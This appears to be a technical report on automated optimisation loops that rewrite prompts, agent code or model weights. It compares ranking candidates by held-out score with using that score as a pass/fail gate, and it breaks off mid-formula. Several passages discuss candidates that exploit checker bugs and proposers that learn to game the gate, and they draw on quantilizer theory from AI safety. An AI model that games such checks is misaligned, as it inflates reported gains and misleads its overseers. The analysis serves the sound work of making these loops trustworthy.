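# Using a validation score as an acceptance gate rather than a selection criterion in automated optimisation loops

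## The parts of an optimisation loop and what a held-out score can decide

An automated optimisation loop is a program that repeatedly changes a prompt, a piece of software, an AI agent or a model, measures how well the changed version works, and keeps or discards it. Such loops have become more common since language models became able to write the changes. Fortune (2026) described one that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left running for two days, in which a coding agent ran 700 experiments on the training of a small language model and found 20 changes that helped. Other loops edit the instructions and tools around a model. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let a model write small edits to its own weights.

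Every optimisation loop needs a rule for what to keep, and the rule usually relies on a score from data that the designers set aside for this purpose. The score can be a selection criterion, where the loop keeps whichever version scores highest. It can also be an acceptance gate, where something else picks a version and the score is used only to check whether that version reaches a required level. The choice affects how far anyone can trust the score afterwards, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

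### One turn of the loop

An optimisation loop might rewrite an AI agent's written instruction. The instruction currently in use is called the *incumbent*, and in this example the agent gets 70% of its tasks right with it.

1. Propose. The *proposer*, usually a language model, reads the incumbent and some record of what went wrong, and writes one or more *candidates*, that is, new versions of the instruction.
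2. Score. The agent works through a set of tasks under each candidate, and a checker marks the answers.
3. Decide. An acceptance rule either puts a candidate in the incumbent's place or leaves the incumbent where it is.
4. Repeat, starting from whichever version now holds the place, until the budget or a stopping rule ends the run.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide the loop in the same way, into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer and a gate. They write the decision in round *t* as *A*, which is 1 if the candidate becomes the incumbent and 0 if the old incumbent stays. The proposer builds its next candidate on the surviving version, so accepting a bad candidate (a *false acceptance*) can also harm later rounds.

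### Four sets of data

A careful loop divides its tasks into four sets by how they may be used. *Feedback* data, often called training data, are tasks whose questions, answers and failures the proposer may read. The loop may score and rank candidates on *search* data any number of times, and a candidate's score on them is its *search score*. *Validation* data are not used to write or rank candidates, and a candidate's score on them is its *held-out score*. *Audit* data are not used for any decision, only to measure how much the loop actually gained. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) explains why audit data are needed: correcting an overstated gain takes test tasks that the gate never uses for selection.

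Zhang and Li had ample data for this scheme. From 14,738 mathematics problems, they set aside a fixed gate set of 500 and a fixed test set of 500. Each generation drew another 500 for the model to answer and study, and its programs could read the questions and answers of the remaining 13,238. Many loops have far less data. In *Veritas* (2026), which improves the programs that check agents' work, one benchmark supplied 43 tasks for fitting, 19 for validation and 27 for testing.

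A dataset's name is not a reliable guide to how the loop uses it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) call the data behind the acceptance decision the "selection set" and reserve "held-out" for 600 items that never enter selection, which this report calls an audit set. According to *GEPA in depth*, DSPy's documentation for a widely used prompt optimiser, the validation set defaults to the training set when the user supplies none. A user who passes in only one dataset will therefore see a validation score computed on the same examples the loop has been training on.

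### How precise one score is

Suppose the held-out set in the instruction-rewriting loop has 100 tasks. An agent that is right on 70% of all such tasks will not score exactly 70 on every set of 100. It may draw an easy set and score 75, or a hard one and score 66. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this scatter. For tasks marked right or wrong, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the variance of a measured accuracy as *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *p* is the true accuracy and *N* the number of tasks. The standard error is the square root:

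√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6 points.

About two thirds of such scores fall within one standard error of the true accuracy, here between about 65% and 75%, and about 95% fall within two, between 61% and 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With 19 tasks, the size of that *Veritas* validation set, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 10.5 points.

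Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise in a score. Data noise comes from the choice of questions in the set, while prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Averaging several attempts per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang illustrates data noise with a case similar to this one, in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if neither model varies its answers, the two-question lead is weak evidence, because the count of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5.

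A loop compares two scores, so the uncertainty of the difference matters more than that of either score. If the candidate and incumbent were tested on separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points (4.6 times √2). Testing both on the same tasks prevents either from getting an easier set. Wang found across many evaluations that the standard error of such a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score, so 4.6 points is a reasonable first estimate. It would be smaller for two nearly identical instructions.

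### Five jobs for a held-out score

Once the loop has a held-out score, designers can put it to five uses.

A held-out score can be *feedback to the proposer*. Zhang and Li's system gives later editing sessions each earlier candidate's accuracy on the gate set, its gain with a confidence interval, and the identifiers of the problems it fixed or broke, but never a problem's text. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a loop that revises a research agent's own code. The agent doing the revising reads the grades of all earlier versions.

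A held-out score can *rank* candidates, either to choose a winner or the parents of the next candidates. GEPA does both. It draws parents from the programs that score best on at least one validation example, and returns the program with the highest overall score at the end.

It can act as a *gate*: a yes-or-no decision on one candidate, made by comparing its score with a *pass mark*.

A held-out score can be a *stopping signal*. Zhang and Li's loop ends after three generations in a row without an accepted edit. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) ends its loop after five passes through the training data without an improvement in validation accuracy.

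Last, a held-out score can be the *final report*, the number people quote when the run is over. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reserves a private score for this in the part of the system that searches for solutions to research problems. When a task has hidden data, the system uses a public score to choose the parents and the answer, then reports the answer's private score.

| System and score | Feedback | Ranking | Gate | Stopping | Final report comes from |
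|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li, gate set | Yes, statistics only | Yes, best of eight | Yes, any gain above zero | Yes | Separate test set |
| Srikanth and colleagues, private grade | Yes | Yes, best so far | Same rule as the ranking | No, fixed length | Four outside benchmarks |
| Jiang and colleagues, validation set | No | Yes, best saved version | No | Yes | Separate test set |
| Ganesan, private score in the search loop | No | No | No | No | The private score itself |

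Each decision based on a score makes that score less reliable as a final report, because the surviving version may have been partly lucky on those particular tasks. Zhang and Li used their gate set for four jobs, and accuracy on it rose by 2.50 points over five generations. Accuracy on the test set, which they used for no decisions, rose by 1.45 points. The *overstatement* is the difference between the gain on decision data and the gain on fresh data, here about one point. With 500 problems in each set, chance alone could produce a gap of that size, so the case illustrates overstatement but is only weak evidence that the decisions caused it.

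### Ranking and gating differ in one line

Here is a loop that selects by held-out score:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidates = propose(incumbent, feedback)
    finalist   = highest(candidates, by search_score)
    incumbent  = highest([incumbent, finalist], by held_out_score)
```

And here is one that uses the held-out score as a gate:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidates = propose(incumbent, feedback)
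    finalist   = highest(candidates, by search_score)
    incumbent  = finalist if held_out_score(finalist) >= PASS_MARK else incumbent
```

The selecting loop always keeps whichever of two versions has the higher held-out score, so after 50 rounds on the same tasks, the incumbent is the highest scorer of the 51 versions compared. In the gated loop, the designer chooses `PASS_MARK` before the run. If it is 75, the loop treats finalists scoring 76 and 90 the same, and nothing in it pushes the held-out score above the mark.

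If `PASS_MARK` is replaced with the incumbent's own held-out score and the finalist must beat it, the line still reads like a gate but does the same thing as the selecting line, with ties going to the incumbent. This rule is *greedy acceptance*, and much of the literature of 2026 calls it a gate. Gao and colleagues describe a "greedy gate" of this kind as a common approach. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule as a formula that accepts an edit if the edited version's average validation score exceeds the current version's. Its main example is the "held-out gate" in *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Karpathy's loop, which keeps a change only when it strictly improves the validation score, as a greedy hill-climber. The rule is the same, and "hill-climber" is the better name for it because each accepted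 change raises the held-out score.

AIDE² shows how easily the two descriptions can be confused. Srikanth and colleagues write that they keep a rewrite only if its private grade improves on the incumbent's, and their equations define the incumbent as the highest-graded agent so far. The loop accepted 7 of 99 proposals, but this low *pass rate* (the share of submitted candidates that the rule accepts) does not show that the rule is strict, because any running maximum produces a low pass rate. A sequence of 100 random numbers sets about four new records, on average, after its first entry. The better evidence that AIDE² found real improvements is that its final agent also beat the starting agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

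Greedy acceptance can let an edit through on a very small gain. The third edit that Zhang and Li's gate accepted raised the score by 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000 (500 problems with four attempts each). Gao and colleagues found that, across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.59% of the updates accepted by the greedy rule were inferior, compared with 2.78% under their own statistical gate.

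### Fixed and moving pass marks

A *fixed pass mark* is a required score that someone sets before the run and that does not change with the results. A *moving pass mark* depends on the incumbent, with or without an allowance in either direction; greedy acceptance is a moving mark with no margin. Suppose the incumbent instruction scored 70 on its 100 held-out tasks, and a candidate that scored 76 then takes its place. The lowest score that passes develops like this:

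| Rule | While the incumbent has 70 | After the incumbent has 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark of 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Moving, tolerates a loss of 3 points | 67 | 73 |
| Moving, ties pass | 70 | 76 |
| Greedy acceptance | 71 | 77 |
| Moving, requires a gain of 5 points | 75 | 81 |

Fixed thresholds are less common in this literature. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) sets a minimum review score of 0.60 for admitting a new skill to an agent's library, or 0.75 if the skill opens a new category. Of 85 skills already in the library, all would have passed the lower threshold and 52 would have passed the higher one. However, the review score measures the quality of the written skill rather than accuracy on held-out tasks, and the thresholds were not yet blocking any skills when these counts were made.

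Moving marks vary in strictness. *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, requires a candidate to at least match the deployed version on an average of two test scores, and then requires a live comparison and a human's approval. Ganesan's gate on changes to the system's own prompts and tools tolerates a loss of up to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, on both the tasks the proposer learned from and the held-out ones. It also caps cost at 1.5 times the incumbent's and sends any gain above 0.3 to a human, which is sensible because a sudden leap may mean that the candidate exploits a flaw in the scoring. A rule of this kind screens out harmful changes but doesn't require improvement. Small losses can therefore add up. Three accepted losses of 3 points would take the instruction in the example from 70 to 61 without one failed check.

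At the strict end, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the lower confidence bound of the gain, not just the measured gain, to reach a set minimum, and it does not let protected measures fall beyond a tolerance. The loop can still raise its validation score under a required margin, but it can accept fewer candidates along the way. Starting from 70 out of 100, a rule that requires a 5-point gain each time can accept at most six candidates, while greedy acceptance could accept thirty with one-point gains. Wang and colleagues' SAGE gate adds a statistical test and a cap on newly broken tasks to greedy acceptance, and at its loosest setting it is the same as greedy acceptance.

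Several systems mix ranking and gating. Zhang and Li grade eight candidates on the gate set, take the best, and merge it only if its gain is above zero. *GRASP* (2026) first removes candidates that break too many previously solved tasks or fail to fix more than they break, then applies the highest-scoring one left. In both, the same data rank and gate the candidates, so the gate offers no independent check on the ranking. HarnessEvolve runs its "performance gate" on training batches of 40 tasks and uses the validation set to pick the highest-scoring saved version. To pass the gate, a candidate must do at least as well as the current version and lose no more than 2.5 points (one task) on either of the two previous batches.

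A reader can classify a loop, whatever its parts are called, by asking how the run would change if a candidate that passed had scored ten points higher on the held-out data. If the threshold is fixed and the loop uses the score for nothing else, the run would continue exactly as before. If the threshold moves with accepted scores, the next candidate would face a higher one. If the loop ranks candidates by score, a different candidate might have won.

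## What goes wrong when the highest score wins

Suppose the proposer in the instruction-rewriting loop writes 20 candidates, and each would get 70% of all such tasks right, the same as the incumbent. The loop tests each candidate on its own random draw of 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard error of each score is 4.6 points, so most scores land between 65 and 75, but the highest of the 20 averages about 78.6. On average, the loop will record a gain of about 8.6 points even though the candidate it keeps is no better than the incumbent.

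If the loop chose a candidate at random, its score would be right on average. The highest score tends to be too high because the loop chooses it for being high. A candidate can come first because it is better or because it was tested on easier tasks. These 20 are equally good, so the winner came first by luck, and on new tasks it averages 70%.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for managers who rank projects by estimated value. A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner with the option whose true value is highest. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's estimate minus its true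 value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

### The size of the error

When *K* candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score is too high by

κ_K × *e*

on average. Here *e* is the standard error of one score and κ_K is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With a true accuracy of 70%, the highest score is too high by this many points:

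| Candidates | 25 tasks each | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 5.7 |

The error grows slowly as candidates are added, rising by about a third from 20 candidates to 100. Like the standard error, it halves when the number of tasks quadruples.

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the error smaller. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. Their scores then have a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²), and the share of the variance that reflects real differences, the *reliability*, is *r* = *s*²/σ². On average:

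- the winner's score is κ_K × σ above the average candidate;
- its true accuracy is *r* × κ_K × σ above the average candidate;
- its score is too high by the rest, (1 − *r*) × κ_K × σ.

If the 20 candidates average 70% but their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, then σ is 6.8 and *r* is 0.54. The winner scores about 82.7%, and its true accuracy is about 76.9%. Choosing the highest score finds a much better instruction than a random pick would, but overstates its accuracy by 5.8 points. This error is largest when the candidates are equally accurate, and it shrinks towards zero as their true differences grow and *r* approaches 1.

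### Errors that all candidates share

So far, each candidate has been tested on its own tasks. Most loops test all candidates on the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, so *e* should include only the error that differs between candidates.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the difference with two equally good options, whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate, which is the one chosen, is too high that often. If the errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time and is right on average. In the example with 20 equal candidates, if half of the error variance were shared, *e* would fall from 4.6 to 3.2 points, and the winner's score would be about 6 points too high relative to the others instead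 of 8.6.

When the candidates are rewrites of one instruction, it is realistic to assume that half of the error variance in a candidate's measured gain is specific to that candidate. In Hu and Tang's runs, this share was between 44% and 60%. The rest was common to all candidates in the round, partly because the loop compared them all with the same incumbent. This shared error averages zero on newly drawn tasks, but may not on tasks the loop has used before.

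### When the result itself gets worse

Optimising a noisy score can lead to a bad choice, although an inflated score doesn't always mean the choice was bad. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this for classifiers in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples and, on each, adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which is estimated by repeatedly holding back part of the training data for testing. The estimated error kept falling, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because later adjustments fitted noise in the sample.

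They found the same thing on real data. One version of their classifier had a single setting for all input features, and a more flexible version had a separate setting for each. The flexible version did worse on most of 13 benchmarks, although it could imitate the simple one exactly and so would never do worse if measurement were perfect. On a heart disease dataset, it had the better selection score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Its search had more settings to adjust and so more ways to fit noise in the selection score.

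Cawley and Talbot also concluded that a selection score's variance matters at least as much as its bias. A score that is 5 points too high for every candidate still ranks them correctly, while a score that is right on average but varies widely may rank them in the wrong order.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured these effects in language-model loops. Models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the proposer received the current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored them on the same 16, 64 or 256 selection items every round and applied greedy acceptance to the best rewrite. Hu and Tang measured the instructions' true accuracy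 on an audit set of 600 further items.

Hu and Tang pre-registered the main study, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. They used eight random seeds per setting. The failures shown to the proposer came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurement without showing the proposer more failures. In the table, "excess" is the final selection score minus accuracy on the 600 fresh items, and "real gain" is the improvement on those items. All figures are in points.

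| Model size and task | Excess: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

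With 16 items in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 points above fresh accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 items. The Banking77 loops with 16 items gained 12.5 points on the selection score, but their fresh accuracy ended slightly below where it had started. Some of the excess comes from which items were drawn for the selection set, since they may have been easy for the starting instruction too. After subtracting the starting instruction's excess, Hu and Tang found that the excess in the later rounds averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

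Most proposals were harmful, which made the problem worse. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 fresh items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the instruction they would replace. The average later rewrite was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse. Using a larger model to propose rewrites made little difference.

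The formula shows that picking the highest score can replace the incumbent with a worse candidate when the candidates are weak on average. Suppose the incumbent's true performance and its score are both 70%, but the 20 candidates average only 60%, again with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best scorer gets about 73%, but its true performance is about 67%. The loop accepts it and records a gain of 3 points when performance has actually fallen by 3. Testing one candidate at a time doesn't avoid this. If a single candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the measured gain, say 4.6 points, greedy acceptance lets it through about one time in six. The measured gain of a candidate accepted this way is on average 7 points too high.

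The formula predicted the average overstatement well for candidates that the loops accepted in the first round, before they reused any items. Hu and Tang observed an average overstatement of 9.1 points with 16 items, compared with a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 items, compared with a predicted 3.8. The formula was much less accurate for single settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the overstatement for the four accepted candidates was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0. The formula is accurate enough to plan the size of a selection set, but not to correct the result of one run.

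### Luck that stays with the incumbent

When a loop reuses the same selection tasks, one lucky score can block later improvements. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 72% is accepted after scoring 78% on 100 tasks. As long as the loop keeps those tasks, the instruction's score stays 6 points too high. A later candidate with a true accuracy of 75% will usually score about 75% and be rejected.

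Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. To replace an incumbent with a lucky score, a newcomer has to be better by roughly the amount of the luck, or be equally lucky. The size of this unintended margin is uncertain because the newcomers are rewrites of the incumbent and may inherit some of its luck on the same items.

Several of their results fit this account. With 16 items, the measured gains of candidates accepted against an earlier winner were 5.2 points too high, whereas the formula for fresh items gives 9.7. Acceptances also became rare. In runs with 256 selection items, 61% of first-round candidates scored above the incumbent, compared with 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20.

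Lock-in is less clearly harmful. In those late rounds, 16% of candidates did better than the incumbent on the fresh items, so greedy acceptance may have missed real improvements. But only 2.3% of candidates beat the incumbent by more than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the fresh measurement, so there may have been few real improvements left to find.

Lock-in may even help when most proposals are harmful. In one setting, TREC with 64 items, Hu and Tang drew new selection items every round. These loops accepted 33 candidates across three seeds, compared with 16 for loops that reused their items, and a larger share of the 33 were harmful. Their final real gain was also smaller, at 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three seeds in an exploratory experiment are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that fresh items alone may not improve a greedy loop, because each new set gives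 bad candidates another chance to score well by luck.

### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang ran the same check on GEPA and on MIPROv2, another optimiser in the DSPy library. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start, searches among them by validation score and, like GEPA, returns the program with the best score. The table compares the gain implied by that score with the gain on 600 fresh items, averaged over five seeds. GEPA had a budget of 2,250 scored answers per run.

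| Optimiser and task | 16 validation items: reported | Real | 256 validation items: reported | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA overstated its gain on TREC by 26.5 points. The problem did not depend on a poor starting instruction. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best earlier program, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. They note that GEPA's published results use separate test sets, so these figures concern the validation scores a user sees during a run, not the published results.

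GEPA's overstated scores did not lead to worse programs. Its real gain on TREC was about the same with 16 validation items as with 256, and the difference on Banking77 was within the noise. The likely reason is that the smaller set gave GEPA far more programs to choose from, which made up for scoring each one less accurately. Testing a candidate on 16 items takes a sixteenth as many answers as testing it on 256, so on the same budget GEPA collected 91 programs instead of 9.

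MIPROv2 lacked that compensation because its list of instructions was nearly the same in both conditions. On TREC, the larger validation set doubled the real gain, from 5.8 to 11.4 points, and did so in all five seeds. Better measurement helped when it did not reduce the search, though it required 16 times as many evaluations.

### When choosing the highest score is harmless

Other studies also find that selection usually works but that the winning scores are too high. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 optimised prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 points on test data. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each got one fewer test example right. The optimiser had also used the validation examples as feedback, so the smaller gain on test data isn't due to selection alone.

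The winner's score can overstate its real performance by only a small amount. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from tuning prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. That gap is larger than the overstatement itself, because the reference spreads its choice over all the shortlisted prompts, so part of the gap is the winner's real advantage over the others. The paper also reports repeatedly choosing the winner on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half. Those scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score.

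In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven public collections of runs that tuned the settings of machine-learning models. They checked whether each run ended with a version that did worse on test data than one it had selected earlier. Among runs that achieved a measurable improvement at some point, about 60% had no such loss, while about 10% lost everything they had gained and ended below their starting point. Losses varied widely between collections. One collection had almost none, while in others more than half of the runs lost something. Schneider and colleagues point out that this kind of loss requires a gap between validation and test scores, but that such a gap does not always cause it.

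Taking the highest score is therefore reasonable when a loop chooses once among candidates from the same source, tests them all equally well, and reports a result measured on other data. Under the normal model above, the top scorer then still has the highest expected accuracy. This no longer holds when testing is unequal, because a candidate tested on only ten tasks can come first by luck far more easily than one tested on a hundred.

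The size of the gain matters too. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares validation gains with the expected maximum of *K* normal draws. In one run, a validation gain of 6.0 points was larger than luck would explain, and the gain on the test set was 4.4 points. A smaller validation gain in another run did not carry over to the test set. The paper presents the comparison as a rough diagnostic, not a tested acceptance rule.

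Choosing the highest score works less well when the incumbent is already good, since most changes to it may be harmful and the best of several weak candidates can still beat it by luck. None of the alternatives to greedy acceptance that Hu and Tang tested, including stricter rules, reliably beat it over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items did remove the average bias in the reported gain. Without such a check, the winning score is a poor basis for decisions that depend on its actual level, such as whether an agent is accurate enough to deploy.

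## What a pass mark changes, and what it costs

Suppose the instruction-rewriting loop has a fixed pass mark of 78% on 100 held-out tasks. One candidate in ten has a true accuracy of 80%, and the other nine match the incumbent's 70%. The loop tests every candidate at the gate, each on its own random draw of tasks.

By the normal approximation, a 70% candidate reaches the mark about 5% of the time and an 80% candidate about 73% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates:

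| True accuracy | Submitted | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| 70% | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| All | 1,000 | 118 | 882 |

The gate passes 11.8% of candidates, and about 62% of those are good, compared with 10% of all candidates submitted. A good candidate is about 15 times as likely to pass as a worthless one (73% against 5%), so passing multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by about 15. The share of passing candidates that are good still depends on the proposer. It would be about 13% if only one submitted candidate in 100 were good, and about 94% if half were.

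Candidates that pass a mark of 78% score about 81% on average, but their true accuracy averages only 76%, which is below the mark. Most of the gap between score and accuracy comes from the worthless candidates, which needed chance to raise their scores by more than nine points on average to pass.

### A limit on how common a rare problem can become

Let *b* be the share of submitted candidates with some unwanted property, and *p* the pass rate. Then the share of accepted candidates with that property is at most *b*/*p*:

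P(bad | accepted) = P(bad and accepted) / P(accepted) ≤ P(bad) / P(accepted) = *b*/*p*.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that makes the checker mark every answer right. That candidate will always pass, but if 11.8% of all candidates pass, at most one accepted candidate in 118 is an exploit, however high the exploit scores.

Under selection by score, the exploit is chosen whenever it appears, and it has a 2% chance of appearing among 20 candidates and a 63% chance among 1,000. The best of *K* candidates can be bad only if at least one of the *K* is, so the chance of choosing a bad one is at most *K* × *b*. A gate with a pass rate *p* of 10% has the same limit as choosing the best of ten, since both can make a rare problem at most ten times as common. But *K* grows as a selecting loop tries more candidates, while the gate's limit for each accepted candidate stays the same as long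 as *b* and *p* do.

The proof holds for scoring errors of any size or shape, but *b* must describe the candidates that reach the gate. This value can rise if the proposer learns what passes.

### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers have studied a nearly identical rule. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a base distribution of actions instead of taking the single best action. The base distribution might be the actions people would ordinarily take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, states that picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of picking from the whole distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

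This is the *b*/*p* limit with an average cost in place of a probability. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the top tenth of actions, and choosing only from that tenth multiplies the average cost by ten. A gate that takes the first candidate to pass works like a quantilizer whose base distribution is the proposer's output and whose *q* is the pass rate.

Taylor also showed that no rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. Under that limit, no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A rule therefore scores highest by making the top-scoring actions exactly 1/*q* times as likely and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

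The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the proposer often writes harmful candidates, the gate may pass many of them. *When to use quantilization* therefore requires that the losses the score misses have a limited average in the base distribution. A reader commenting on that essay asks whether pass/fail grading would stop teachers from teaching to the test. According to the reply, the theory covers hiring at random from teachers who already score above a threshold, but not setting a threshold that teachers then respond to. In the second case, every teacher might exploit the test as far as possible. A proposer that sees the gate's results is like the teachers in the second case.

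MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which matters for a loop that accepts many edits. If each edit does separate harm, the total expected harm is still at most 1/*p* times what unfiltered edits would cause. But some harms may need a particular combination of edits. At a 10% pass rate, each acceptance can make a given edit ten times as likely, so a given sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely.

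### Submitting many candidates

If each worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing and the loop submits 20 of them, each tested on fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After 45 such submissions, it is 90%.

If the loop reuses the same 100 tasks and half the error variance is common to all candidates, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes falls to about a third. The average number of false acceptances is still one, so they come in clusters, with several worthless candidates passing when the task set is easy and nearly every candidate failing when it is hard.

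The loop can avoid most of this problem by ranking the 20 candidates on search tasks and submitting only the winner. If all 20 are worthless, the chance that any of them passes falls from 64% to 5%, because the winner's luck on the search tasks doesn't carry over to the held-out ones. Ranking also helps when some candidates are good. Suppose again that one in ten is, and that the loop scores each on 100 search tasks. The top scorer is good about 70% of the time. Roughly half of these finalists pass the gate, and about 97% of those that pass are good, compared with 62% when every candidate goes to the gate. Ranking requires 2,000 scored answers on search tasks per finalist.

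However, ranking candidates before the gate increases the effect of any flaw the two stages share. If the same faulty checker marks both sets of tasks, the one-in-1,000 exploit wins the ranking whenever it is among the 20. It then makes up about 2% of finalists and nearly 4% of accepted candidates, compared with less than 1% of accepted candidates when every candidate goes straight to the gate. A separate set of tasks protects against luck on particular tasks, but catching this exploit would take a different checker.

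### How strongly a gate selects

A strict gate also favours lucky candidates. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies are normally distributed around 70%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the standard error of a score. Their scores then have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and a pass mark just above 78% passes one candidate in ten. The table compares the first candidate to pass with the winners of searches of different sizes, using the formula for the best of *K* given earlier.

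| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average score | Average true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to pass a 10% mark | 1.76 | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 91.0% | 80.5% |

In every row, half of the score's lead over the average candidate is luck, because the reliability of the scores is one half. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, gives a formula that also covers errors that depend on quality. For normal distributions, the share of the lead that reflects real quality is the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the score.

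Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write this share as (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) for very high scores, where *a* is the variance of true quality, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance. If the variance of quality is four times that of the error and the two are independent, 80% of a high score's lead is real. If they instead have a correlation of 0.5, so that better candidates tend to have errors in their favour, the share falls to 71%.

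A gate with a 10% pass rate therefore selects slightly more strongly than choosing the best of ten. Its advantage over selection by score is that the selection pressure doesn't increase with the number of candidates. After 1,000 candidates, luck accounts for about 10.5 points of the highest score, but about 5.7 points of the score of a candidate accepted by the gate, whether it was the tenth or the thousandth submitted.

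The gate also does better than the best of ten for the same average number of candidates. It stops early when a strong candidate appears and continues when none has. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply a classical result about this trade-off to language models. If each draw has a fixed cost *c* and the distribution of rewards is known, the best policy is to keep drawing until a reward reaches a fixed threshold τ, chosen so that

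E[max(0, *v* − τ)] = *c*,

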